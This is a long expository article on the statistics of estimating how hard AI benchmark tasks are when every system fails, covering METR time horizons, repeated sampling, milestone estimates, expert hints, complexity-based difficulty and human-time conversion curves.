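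Both reanalyses of AI benchmarks that estimate difficulty from results rely on one of these fixes. Ho and colleagues use a penalty with a default strength of 0.1, but they apply it in a least-squares fit, so its effect differs from that in the table. For Epoch AI's public index, *Methodology* now describes a Bayesian fit with explicit priors. In their reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian use a more informative prior, centered on the typical difficulty of tasks that take humans the same time. If every system fails a 20-hour task, its estimated difficulty is therefore roughly what the conversion curve predicts for 20 hours, adjusted upward for the failures. That estimate is sensible if human time is a good guide to difficulty at that length, but the failures can't confirm that assumption.

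### The problems OpenAI left out

OpenAI excluded the hardest tasks when it tried to predict GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a benchmark of problems that ask for short Python functions. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the researchers extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. They registered their predictions before training finished.

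They worked with the logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over problems, and found that it followed a power law in the amount of computing power $C$:

$$-\mathrm{E}\left[\ln(\text{pass rate})\right] = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the smaller models ($k$ is not the slope of the success curve). Because the average uses logarithms, small pass rates affect it strongly. The logarithm of a 1% pass rate is −4.6, that of a 0.01% pass rate is −9.2, and that of a zero pass rate is minus infinity, so one problem that a model never solves would make the whole average infinite. In practice, OpenAI explains, very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate, so the researchers fitted the power law only to problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in many attempts.

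The "GPT-4 Technical Report" set aside the 15 hardest problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Its predictions of GPT-4's performance were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

Leaving out the 15 problems was reasonable and openly reported, but it limits what the result shows. The experiment is good evidence that once weak models pass occasionally, pass rates can follow a predictable path across a thousandfold increase in computing power. OpenAI suggested that the same relationship holds for all the problems in the set, but the experiment couldn't check this for the excluded ones. Forecasting performance on a task that no system has ever passed is like forecasting performance on those 15 problems.

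### Why Epoch's hardest benchmarks may look too hard

Ho and colleagues suspect that their difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks are somewhat too high. This seems to contradict the argument that failures are consistent with any higher difficulty, which implies that the true value could be far above the estimate.

The two statements are about different things. Bias is the average error of a method over many repetitions of the same measurement, whereas an upper limit depends on what a single set of results rules out. Consider a benchmark of 20 equally hard questions whose true difficulty is 5, and a system of ability 3. With a slope of 1, the system should pass 12% of the questions, or 2.4 on average. In any one test it might pass more or fewer:

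| Questions passed | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 5.9 |
| 0 | infinite |

Passing one task instead of two raises the estimate by 0.7, while passing three instead of two lowers it by only 0.5. In about 8% of tests the system passes nothing, and the estimate is infinite without a penalty or prior. Firth's method would give an estimate of 6.7 in those tests, which is above the true value of 5, but someone who saw only the zeros couldn't rule out 6.7 or even 60.

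At the flat end of the success curve, small differences in score correspond to large differences in difficulty, so chance can push an estimate up a long way, and very high values are hard to exclude. Ho and colleagues give this flatness as their reason for suspecting overestimates, noting that few systems do well on the newest benchmarks. A strong enough penalty could still pull the estimates below the true values, so their suspicion is a judgment about the net effect.

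The slope is another source of error. If a system of ability 2.5 scores 2%, the benchmark's difficulty is 6.4 with a slope of 1 but 3.8 with a slope of 3, and uniformly low scores aren't enough to determine the slope. Filtering probably adds to the bias. When a benchmark's makers discard questions that current systems pass, they discard some that those systems got right by luck and keep some that the systems failed by bad luck, so new systems of the same ability would tend to score slightly higher.

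A forecaster who accepts the caveat might reasonably lower the central estimate for a hard benchmark. But the caveat gives no reason to exclude higher values, which remain just as compatible with the low scores.

### Whether a known solution supplies the missing limit

Benchmark makers usually know that their tasks are possible, often because a person has done them. This rules out infinite difficulty, but to set an upper limit, the forecaster has to know where that person falls on the difficulty scale.

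Suppose a person also attempts the task that the four systems failed, and passes. The likelihood then peaks at a difficulty of 4.8 if that person's ability on the AI scale is 6, and at 7.7 if it is 12. This pass makes the estimate finite, but the estimate depends heavily on the person's ability, which nobody has measured. It also assumes that people and AI systems find the same tasks hard. METR avoids placing people on the scale by using the time they need to complete a task, but the upper limit then depends on the assumption that human time measures difficulty.

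Hernández-Orallo tries to measure difficulty without human comparisons. His test consists of sequences to continue, such as a list of countries that starts with Italy, Slovenia and Croatia and follows the Mediterranean coast clockwise. Because the test maker starts from the rule, they can calculate the difficulty before anyone attempts the question. The difficulty, in bits, is the amount of information needed to state the rule to a fixed language model, plus the logarithm of the number of words and word fragments the model processes in applying it. In theory, the maximum effort needed to find the rule by systematic search doubles with every extra bit. The test maker may have missed a shorter statement of the rule, so the figure is an upper limit on the difficulty, which failed attempts can't provide.

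Across twelve language models, this measure of difficulty had a rank correlation of −0.79 with performance, so the models tended to do worse on questions with more bits. The method depends on building each question around a known short rule, so it would be hard to apply to a month-long software project, where nobody can write down the solution in advance and count its bits.

### When the task is broken

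Sometimes every system fails because the task is faulty. The answer key may be wrong, or an automatic test may reject correct programs. No amount of ability helps with such a task, and it looks the same in a table of results as an extremely hard one.

Broken tasks are concentrated among those that every system fails. Suppose that 10% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible to pass and that every system fails the same 20% of the sound ones. Then 10% of the benchmark is broken and another 18% is sound but too hard for any current system, so about 36% of the tasks that every system fails are broken. As systems improve, they pass more of the hard tasks and the broken share grows. Near the end of a benchmark's useful life, a forecaster may be trying to predict when systems will pass tasks that are impossible.

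Expert mathematicians wrote and checked FrontierMath's problems, but many still contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, the hardest tier, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed another 7, or 38% in total. Some of those errors may not have affected scoring, but any estimate of Tier 4's difficulty made before the correction partly reflected mistakes in the benchmark.

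A recorded human pass is the best protection against mistaking a faulty task for a hard one. If a person has completed the task under the same instructions and automatic scoring as the AI systems, the scoring accepts at least one solution. METR used this kind of shared setup for its human and AI attempts. But Nguyen and Fithian report that usable human times were missing for 29% of the tasks, in some cases because too few people succeeded. If no person has passed a task either, the failures could plausibly come from an error in the task rather than its difficulty.

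A forecaster can also account for the possibility that a task is impossible, either by capping the success curve below 100% or by assigning that possibility some probability. The forecast then reflects this uncertainty, but it also includes another explanation that fits a series of failures perfectly.

### When difficulty is more than one number

Everything so far has relied on placing tasks on a single line from easy to hard. One of the questions Nguyen and Fithian list for any time horizon is whether one number per task and one per system describe the results well, or whether more numbers would fit significantly better. They assume in their analysis that one each is enough.

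Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same benchmark data, which found that two components explain most of the variation in scores. The larger one corresponds roughly to their single ability number. The other, nicknamed "Claudiness", reflects strong coding but weak vision and mathematics, a pattern typical of Claude models.

If performance depends on two skills, such as general ability and vision, a task that every system fails might be only moderately hard overall but require good vision, which all the tested systems lack. Systems could then suddenly start passing it when a developer improves their vision, even if general ability grows slowly. Early passes are therefore more plausible than they would be if ability were a single scale. Very late passes are more plausible too, because developers might not be improving the missing skill.

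When a task needs several skills, failure by every system still doesn't set an upper limit on the task's difficulty. The likelihood of that result rises as the task demands more of any of those skills. The lower limit becomes less secure, because a system with high general ability may fail a task that a generally weaker system with the right skill would pass. The results also don't reveal which skill is missing. To find out, a tester has to look at how the attempts failed or try related tasks that need only one of the skills.

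### When a system passes everything

The same argument applies to a system that passes every task. The passes become more probable as its assumed ability rises, so the passes set a lower limit on its ability but no upper limit. If a system passes each of four tasks of difficulty 0, 1, 2 and 3 once, the likelihood of those results is 0.05 for an ability of 1.7, 0.82 for 5 and 1.00 for 20, the same values as for the four failures. This is why METR's formula would give such a system an infinite horizon.

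One failed task may not be enough to limit a system's estimated ability. Suppose a system passes every task except one that all other systems also fail, and the task's difficulty is estimated from the same results. The fit can then raise the system's ability without limit and the task's difficulty even faster, making the results more and more probable under the model. If the difficulty comes from an independent source, such as how long the task takes humans, the failure does hold the estimated ability down, but it would do so only weakly.

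To show that a system cannot do something dangerous, developers need an upper limit on its ability. To set that limit, they need the system to fail well-constructed tasks whose difficulty they know from evidence other than those failures.

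## Getting information out of failed tasks

METR usually gives a system eight attempts at each task. A system that passes a task 31% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing all eight, so eight failures don't prove that a system can't do the task. Testers can learn more by running the system many more times, by recording how far it gets, or by helping it past the point where it is stuck. For some kinds of task, they can also calculate the difficulty without running the systems under test.

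### More attempts at the same task

If a system passes a task with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent, it fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. A forecaster can reject any success rate that would make this probability less than 5%, which leaves

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, rounded. With a success curve of slope 1, each limit on the success rate also sets a lower limit on the task's difficulty:

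| Failures in a row | Success rate is below | Difficulty exceeds the system's ability by at least |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 0.8 units |
| 100 | 3% | 3.5 units |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5.8 units |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 8.1 units |

If every attempt fails, making ten times as many attempts raises the lower limit by 2.3 units, but no number of failures sets an upper limit. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the exact form of this rule and notes that an observed success rate of zero is an estimate, so the true rate may be higher.

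The rule also needs a correction when a forecaster applies it to many tasks, because a system may fail every attempt at one of them by chance. For $M$ tasks attempted $n$ times each, *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) gives an upper limit of $\ln(M/0.05)/n$ on all the success rates. If a system fails 20 tasks 100 times each, the limit is 6%, compared with 3% for a single task.

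The best reason to rerun a failed task is that the system might pass. If its true success rate is 2%, the chance of at least one pass is 15% in eight attempts and 87% in a hundred. One pass in a hundred attempts puts the task about 4.6 units above the system's ability. The 95% interval is wide but has an upper limit, running from 2.9 to 8.3.

### Why a hundred attempts may be worth eight

All of this assumes that attempts are independent. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of METR runs in which one system attempted the same task repeatedly. In 83% of the sets, every run had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and the success rate depended only on the system and the task's length.

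Part of the surplus may be harmless, because two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. A task for which the curve predicts 50% may really have a success rate of 5% or 95%, and most of its sets will then be unanimous even if the runs are independent. The 3/n rule still holds, because it applies to one system's success rate on one task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) likewise distinguishes the outcome, which varies when a task is run again, from the system's underlying success rate under a given grader, which does not.

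A forecaster wants to know how hard a task is for systems in general, but a single system can be unusually bad at a particular task. Nguyen and Fithian allow for this by letting success rates vary among tasks of equal difficulty. A correlation parameter sets how much they vary. If, for illustration, the correlation is 0.3, a hundred failures show only that the typical success rate at that difficulty is below about 30%. Eight failures in independent attempts would give the same limit. A thousand failures lower it to 20%. The money for extra attempts would usually be better spent on testing several different systems.

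Runs can also fail together because they share a cause, such as temporary trouble with the test servers. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, looked for causes like this in METR's data by using start times to group runs into batches. If a cause affected only some batches, runs from the same batch should agree more often than runs from different batches. The estimated extra correlation within batches was about zero in both public releases of the data (−0.04 in the newer one, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.09). This is only mildly reassuring, because in Zhao's simulations the test detected a true extra correlation of 0.1 just 5 to 13% of the time, and it can't detect a cause that affects every batch.

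*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that errors in using tools account for more than half of failed tasks in many evaluations. In one cybersecurity test, some failures were refusals, in which the model ended the attempt or stopped engaging with the task.

A fixed budget can have the same effect. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, runs a simulated network attack called "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A thousand attempts at a third of that budget would presumably all have failed, giving an upper limit of 0.3% on the success rate. That limit would have been correct for the system at that budget but badly misleading about what the model could do with a larger one. Before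 running more attempts, a tester should therefore read the logs of the failed ones and try a larger budget.

### What repeated sampling shows about a set of tasks

Repeated attempts are more informative across a whole set of tasks, because tasks with low but nonzero pass rates give some indication of what the unsolved ones are like. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Coverage grew fairly predictably, and the researchers fitted it with the kind of formula OpenAI had used for GPT-4, replacing computing power with the number of attempts. The fits were less exact than those for training, especially on a benchmark of formal mathematics.

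*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) asked why the average over problems follows a power law. For a single problem with a 1% success rate, the chance that it remains unsolved halves with every 69 attempts. In a set, the easy problems drop out first and the remaining ones are harder, so progress slows. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the result from

$$\text{coverage}(k) = 1 - \mathrm{E}\left[(1-p)^k\right]$$

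where the average runs over the problems' success rates $p$. If the number of problems with very small $p$ is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}$, the unsolved share shrinks in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts. If 40% of the problems remain unsolved after 100 attempts, about 20% will remain after 400 and 10% after 1,600.

A forecaster can use the same assumption to estimate the success rates of the unsolved problems. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and the system has failed each problem 100 times, half of the problems would have a success rate above 0.23%, and 90% would have one between 0.002% and 1.9%. With a slope of 1, the difficulties of that 90% would be between 3.9 and 10.8 units above the system's ability.

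This gives an upper limit for tasks that the system has never passed, but the limit is inferred from the other tasks. It holds only if the unsolved tasks continue the pattern of the solved ones down to the smallest success rates. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) allows for a group of tasks that a model can't solve however often it tries. A hundred attempts can't distinguish these from tasks with a success rate of one in 100,000. The paper also shows that when attempts are correlated, coverage is lower than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

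Zhao used repeated runs to examine whether a system's risk of failure, per minute of human working time, declines as a task goes on, and showed that the success curve cannot establish this. Some analysts had concluded that the risk does decline after fitting survival curves to METR's results, which would make very long tasks easier than a constant risk implies. But the risk could be constant within every task and higher in some tasks than in others. At great lengths, the successes would then come mostly from the low-risk tasks, and the overall curve would look the same as if the risk declined within each task.

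Pairs of runs on the same task can help tell these explanations apart. Suppose a system passes half of all runs on tasks of a certain length. If every task has a 50% success rate, both runs in a pair succeed 25% of the time. If the system always passes half the tasks and never passes the others, both succeed 50% of the time. Agreement between runs therefore shows how much tasks differ in difficulty, provided that runs on the same task are independent and the spread of difficulty doesn't change with length. METR's data are not enough to verify either condition.

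Under these conditions, Zhao found no system for which the data clearly favored a declining risk. Comparing runs from different batches suggested a rising risk for the five leading systems in the older release. In the newer release, that comparison was possible for five leading systems and suggested a rising risk for three. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but kept only tasks with measured human times, the result was inconclusive for all ten. Even if the data clearly showed a rising risk, the cause could be errors accumulating within a task or difficulty for AI growing faster than human time. Testers would have to run the same task at several lengths to tell which.

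The analysis also gives a reason to keep tasks that every system failed. An analyst who can't estimate how hard these tasks are may still need them to estimate other quantities correctly. In Zhao's simulations, dropping the tasks that every system or no system passed moved the estimate by 0.15 to 0.32 toward a declining risk, on a scale where 1 means constant risk. With those tasks included, the error was at most about 0.02.

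### Scoring partial progress

AISI's network range has 32 steps, so a failed attempt can still earn a score between 0 and 31. One system completed 16 steps on average, and the next completed the whole range in some of its attempts. Whether a forecaster could have predicted this from the average depends on how hard the remaining steps were. The table shows the simplest case, in which all steps are equally hard and a run ends at the first failed step:

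| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Runs that complete all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95.3% | 16 | 21% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

In this case, a system that averages 16 steps should already complete about one run in five. But a system that always reaches step 16 and then gets stuck has the same average and never finishes. Step 17 is then itself a task that every run fails. The average of 16 was a useful warning that completion might be close, but it wasn't enough to predict when. Extending the step count in a straight line would probably have given too late a date, since in a chain like this, raising the success rate of each step by three percentage points more than doubles the number of full completions. One range and two successive systems are also too little evidence to test step counts as a forecasting method.

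In Google DeepMind's 2024 evaluations of dangerous capabilities, testers divided a task into milestones, started the system at each one as if it had completed the previous ones, and multiplied the success rates. If a system passes four milestones 20%, 10%, 30% and 5% of the time, its estimated success rate on the whole task is 0.03%. Testers would need about 3,300 complete runs on average to see one success, but they can get a rough estimate from a few dozen runs per milestone.

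The method can also support a strong claim with few failures. On a task called "Implement paper", two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones, and DeepMind reported a success rate below 1 in 2,700 with 97.5% probability. Forty failures on the whole task would have shown only that the rate was below about 9%. The method's bound is lower almost entirely because it multiplies the milestones' success rates together.

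Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, used that record to calculate how many attempts at individual milestones an AI system could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The answer is 185 if every failure sends the system back to the beginning, and 10 if it keeps each milestone it has passed.

Both figures depend on the assumptions that success from a prepared starting point is at least as likely as success from the states the system reaches by itself, and that no hidden factor makes attempts succeed or fail together. Suppose a system passes each of two milestones 10% of the time, but always in the same 10% of deployments, for instance because only those have a working tool. Multiplying the two rates gives 1%, but the system actually completes both milestones 10% of the time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume both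 conditions hold, so their work is a recalculation, not a new test of the method.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024), a study with the evaluation organization Apollo Research, tested milestone estimates on ten multi-step tasks, mostly solved with GPT-4o. It compared the estimates with the success rates in 100 complete runs. When success required submitting every intermediate answer in the prescribed order, the true rate fell outside the 97.5% interval for one task. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside for seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low. Systems had found ways to skip or reorder the milestones, even though the researchers had picked highly sequential tasks.

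A safety assessor who wants to show that a system almost never succeeds can't rely on a method that tends to underestimate the success rate. The bias is less harmful to a forecaster who needs an upper limit on difficulty, because the real task is probably easier than the estimate implies. But the forecaster can use the method only if the system passes every milestone at least once. The test is also old, and it could include only tasks that systems passed often enough to measure in 100 runs, so it doesn't show how the method performs on a task that every system fails.

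### Helping the system along

A tester can give the system a hint that supplies one missing step. If the system then passes, that step was at least part of the obstacle, and the system can do the rest of the task. The tester still doesn't know when a system will find the step unaided, so they also need to measure how much the hint helped.

DeepMind's 2024 evaluations set one, in bits of information. At each step the model produced several possible continuations, which the testers sorted from most to least probable. A human expert went down the list and took the first one that seemed likely to make progress. Taking number $i$ on the list cost $\log_2\big(i(i+1)\big)$ bits, so the first option cost 1 bit, the second 2.6 and the third 3.6. Each bit halved the estimated chance of unaided success:

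$$P(\text{success}) \approx \prod_{j} \frac{1}{i_j\,(i_j+1)}$$

where $i_j$ is the position of the expert's choice at step $j$.

The formula lowers the estimate even for help that the system didn't need. If the expert takes the first option at each of 20 steps, the estimate is $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million, even if nearly every continuation would have worked. Højmark and colleagues also tested this method and found that its estimates had little correlation with the true success rates and were too low on every task. They judged it unreliable for decisions about safety. In their analysis, the right weight for a step compares how likely the model was to take it alone with how likely it was to take it under the expert's selection. That weight is close to 1 when almost any step would work, but DeepMind's formula never gives more than one half.

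Højmark and colleagues recommend established methods for simulating rare events as a replacement. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalyzed DeepMind's milestone runs two years later, but not the expert help. Correctly weighting successes achieved with expert help would be valuable to forecasters because, when every other attempt at a task failed, one such success would give a finite estimate of the success rate and so of the task's difficulty.

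### Measuring the task itself

Hernández-Orallo's sequence test also measures hints in bits, but a fixed reference model receives them instead of the system under test. Its measure of difficulty builds on Levin complexity. If a program of $\ell$ bits solves a problem in $\tau$ steps, a search that tries programs systematically will find it after at most about $2^{\ell}\tau$ steps, and the logarithm of that number is $\ell + \log_2 \tau$. In Hernández-Orallo's version, the programs are hints in ordinary language:

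$$\text{difficulty} = \min_{q}\left[\,c(q \mid x) + \log_2 \tau(q, x)\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is the visible part of the sequence and $q$ is any hint that lets the reference model continue it correctly. The term $c$ measures how improbable the hint is to the model after it has seen $x$, and $\tau$ is the number of tokens the model processes. A hint with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds 10 bits. If the model then needs 4,096 tokens, the difficulty is 22 bits.

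An automated process produced the questions. A Gemini model wrote rules for 151 sequences, of which 107 gave consistent results when a model followed the rule repeatedly. A further check removed sequences that another rule of similar complexity would continue differently. For example, the letters a, b, b, c, c could continue with c (one a, two b's, three c's) or with d (one a, then two of each letter). This left 71 sequences. The reference model, Qwen3-14B, could continue 51 of them correctly with some hint.

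Twelve language models, from small open models to GPT-5.6 Sol, then tried each of those 51 questions three times. To pass, a model had to give the next five terms correctly. The rank correlation between success and difficulty was −0.79 overall, and ranged from −0.37 (for the weakest model) to −0.75 for individual models. The models' abilities on this scale also correlated fairly well with the Epoch index (0.76 for the ten models that appear on both).

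These results are encouraging for a measure that uses no data from the models, but much simpler measures did nearly as well. The improbability of the visible terms alone had a correlation of −0.68 with success, and the measure without running time had one of −0.78. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect only that complicated sequences are hard. A rank correlation also tests only the order of the questions, so it doesn't show how much harder one question is than another, which a forecaster needs to know.

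Differences in difficulty, measured in bits, are hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the fitted curve falls from two thirds at 129 bits to one third at 190. If each bit doubled the search effort, those 61 bits would multiply it by about two billion billion, and a system that searched blindly would go from near-certain success to near-certain failure over a far smaller range. Either the models solve sequences in some way other than blind search, or the calculated difficulties are very noisy. In both cases, a forecaster can't convert bits into computing power or years.

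The numbers also depend on the reference model. The one-third point for GPT-5.6 Sol is 190 bits with Qwen3-14B and 178 with Microsoft's Phi-4. With the smaller Qwen3-8B it is 283, but that figure is extrapolated because the hardest question that model could certify was 190 bits.

The method's upper limit on difficulty would be most useful for a task that every system has failed. Qwen3-14B certified questions of up to 380 bits, far beyond the point where the strongest system tested usually fails, although few of the questions lie beyond that point. Researchers can test whether future systems begin to pass these questions in the predicted order. So far the method covers only sequences, but Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a possible next step.

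### What each method can bound

The methods differ most in what they need before they can limit a task's difficulty from above:

| Method | What it can bound when every attempt fails | What an upper limit on difficulty requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | The system's success rate, at about 3/n | A pass, or an assumption that unsolved tasks resemble solved ones | Attempts may fail for a shared reason |
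| Step counts | How much of the task is within reach | A pass on every remaining step | Later steps may be much harder |
| Milestones | The success rate along one route | At least one pass at every milestone | Other routes and unrealistic starting points |
| Hints or expert choice | Nothing by itself | A helped pass and a correct price for the help | DeepMind's price was wrong |
| Complexity | Search effort for the reference model, from above | A known rule that the reference model can follow | Only sequences, in units that don't convert to other scales |

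## Placing a much harder target on the scale

No AI system has passed a month-long software project, and failures set no upper limit on a task's difficulty, so test results can't place such a project on the difficulty scale. A forecaster needs a property of the project that is known in advance and predicts how hard AI systems will find it. Most use the time a skilled person would need, which managers routinely estimate for month-long projects. A conversion curve, the fitted relation between human time and difficulty for AI, then turns the estimate into a position on the scale.

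Human time is an imperfect measure even of human effort, because it depends on who does the work. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, asks how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915. Most presumably never would have, so the task has no length for them. The problem is milder for ordinary work. METR's task lengths measure how long newcomers take, and in its own small comparison newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. If that ratio held for longer work, a project that takes its maintainer a month would count as 5 to 18 months on METR's scale. The target would then be 2.3 to 4.2 doublings further away, or 1.3 to 2.4 years at Kwa and colleagues' pace of one doubling every 207 days.

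### How well human time predicts difficulty

METR's fit assumes that the conversion curve is a straight line, so that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and let the results of 26 systems on METR's 228 tasks determine the shape. They described the difficulty of task $i$ as

$$D_i = f(\log_2 t_i) + u_{\text{family}(i)} + e_i$$

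where $t_i$ is the human time and $f$ is the conversion curve. The term $u$ is a deviation that all tasks in a family share, and $e_i$ is the task's own deviation. For $f$ they chose a spline, which is a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and required that it never fall as tasks get longer. The fit alternates between estimating the difficulties from the passes and failures, with the current curve as a guide, and redrawing the curve through the new difficulties.

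The result is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from about 2 to 30 minutes, so a system whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

To check the curve, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group from a fit to the other four. Their curved fits had better average scores than their straight-line baseline under all 12 combinations of four scoring rules and three task weightings. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new horizons lie outside METR's published 95% intervals. The straight and curved fits nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the correction changes the past trend more than the starting point for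 a new forecast.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's estimated ability, rescaled to minutes, without passing it through the conversion curve. These estimates match METR's horizons almost exactly ($R^2 = 0.996$), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on software tasks even where the lengths in minutes are wrong.

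### Prediction outside the tested range

Nguyen and Fithian see "no a priori reason" for tasks beyond the suite's 30-hour limit to continue the roughly straight line, and they sketch a hypothetical curve with new flat and steep stretches beyond one day. The possibilities differ by years for a 167-hour target, which is about 2.5 doublings longer than a 30-hour task:

| Conversion curve beyond 30 hours | Added difficulty, in ordinary doublings | Time to get from 30-hour to 167-hour tasks |
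|---|---|---|
| Nearly flat | about 0 | almost none |
| Same slope as before | 2.5 | 1.4 years |
| Twice as steep | 5 | 2.8 years |

The last column assumes that ability keeps growing by one ordinary doubling every 207 days.

Good held-out scores don't help choose between these rows. When an analyst hides a fifth of the task families at random, the rest still include short, medium and long tasks, so the scores only measure predictions within that range. A test of extrapolation would hide the longest tasks instead. For example, an analyst could fit the curve to tasks of up to 4 hours and predict the difficulty of those that take 8 hours or more. Nguyen and Fithian's scores don't include a test of this kind.

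Their curve suggests how such a test could have gone at shorter task lengths. An analyst who had only tasks of up to 2 minutes and extended the line would have predicted that a 30-minute task, almost four doublings longer, was far harder than a 2-minute one. It is barely harder. A second analyst, with tasks of up to 30 minutes, might have extended the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes and expected 5-hour tasks to be almost as easy as 30-minute ones. The first analyst would have forecast too late a date and the second too early, and both could have had excellent scores on held-out families.

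Hiding the longest tasks and predicting results on them from the shorter ones would be worth doing with METR's current data, though the suite has few long tasks and most of their lengths are estimates. The test would also have to be repeated as suites grow, because a line that correctly predicts results on 16-hour tasks from 4-hour ones may still fail at 167 hours.

### Inferring human times from AI results

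*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) uses the conversion curve in the opposite direction, to estimate human times for benchmarks where nobody had timed people. It estimates each task's difficulty from AI results, then converts that difficulty to hours. The data combine METR's 170 original tasks with four other benchmarks, which cover software repairs, machine learning competitions, office work and cybersecurity. About half of the possible pairs of system and task had a recorded result.

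On METR's tasks, the logarithm of human time rose linearly with estimated difficulty ($R^2 = 0.81$), and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. Liu and colleagues used this line to predict times on Cybench, a set of security puzzles from hacking competitions with a recorded time until a human first solved each one. The predictions accounted for 45% of the variation, and 92% of them were between half and twice the recorded time. Two language models that estimated the times from the task descriptions put the puzzles in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times.

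This is useful evidence that the relation between time and difficulty holds on a benchmark that wasn't used to fit the line. But it doesn't cover the tasks a forecaster most wants to place, because Liu and colleagues excluded the Cybench puzzles that no system had solved, whose difficulty estimates would be unreliable. They also found that the horizon of leading systems doubles about every 6 months, close to METR's result. The agreement is only partly independent, because their conversion to hours relies on METR's human times.

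Their line gives the expected time for a task of known difficulty, but a forecaster placing a target knows the time and wants the expected difficulty. Because tasks scatter around the line, this requires a separate regression of difficulty on time. With an $R^2$ of 0.81, reading their line backwards would add about 23% too much difficulty for each doubling of time.

### Other kinds of work

The conversion curve for software may be wrong for other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the same kind of success curve to nine benchmarks with published scores. In early 2025, leading systems had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, contest mathematics and programming. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required operating a computer through its screen. A month-long task of that kind would have been 5 to 7 doublings further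 from the best systems than a month-long programming task.

Measuring AI on chess can produce an error in the other direction. Epoch AI reports a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu in which AI systems of the early 1990s would have had time horizons of hours or days if researchers had measured them at chess. The calculation depends on a speculative link between playing strength and thinking time, but whatever the exact figure, a machine could beat strong players at a game that rewards long thought and still be useless for an hour of office work.

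A horizon is meaningful only if human time predicts difficulty well enough, so METR also excluded any benchmark where, for more than half of the systems, doubling the human time raised the odds of failure by less than 28%. On METR's own suite, a doubling raises them by about 80%. This rule excluded questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos under 2 minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, and extending that decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR suspects that questions about long videos take no more steps than questions about short ones. The price of a job was also a poor substitute for working time. On a benchmark of paid freelance programming, the success of OpenAI's o1 did not correlate significantly with what the job paid.

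On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the time humans needed to answer a question predicted a weaker system's failures fairly well but was only weakly related to a stronger system's failures. METR had few questions over a narrow range of times, so the pattern may be noise. If it is real, it matters for forecasts because the first systems to reach a distant target will be much stronger than those used to fit the conversion curve.

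Human time was an even weaker guide in the largest of these comparisons. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had 41 language models write answers to realistic examples of more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's catalog of occupations. People with experience in the occupation rated the answers and estimated how long the work would take a person. An answer passed if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits. The models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, passed 60% of the time.

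Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human lowered the odds of passing by only 24%. In half of the 22 job families, they could not distinguish the effect of time from zero. When they fitted METR's data, the same increase lowered the odds by 66%.

Mertens and colleagues' fitted curve falls from a 63% pass rate on one-hour tasks to 57% on ten-hour tasks and, if extended to 167 hours, is still just under 50%. By METR's definition, the models together would have a 50% horizon of about 100 hours. That number has almost no practical meaning, because on such a flat curve a gain of 2.5 percentage points in the pass rate more than doubles the horizon. For this reason, they prefer to track the pass rate at a fixed task length.

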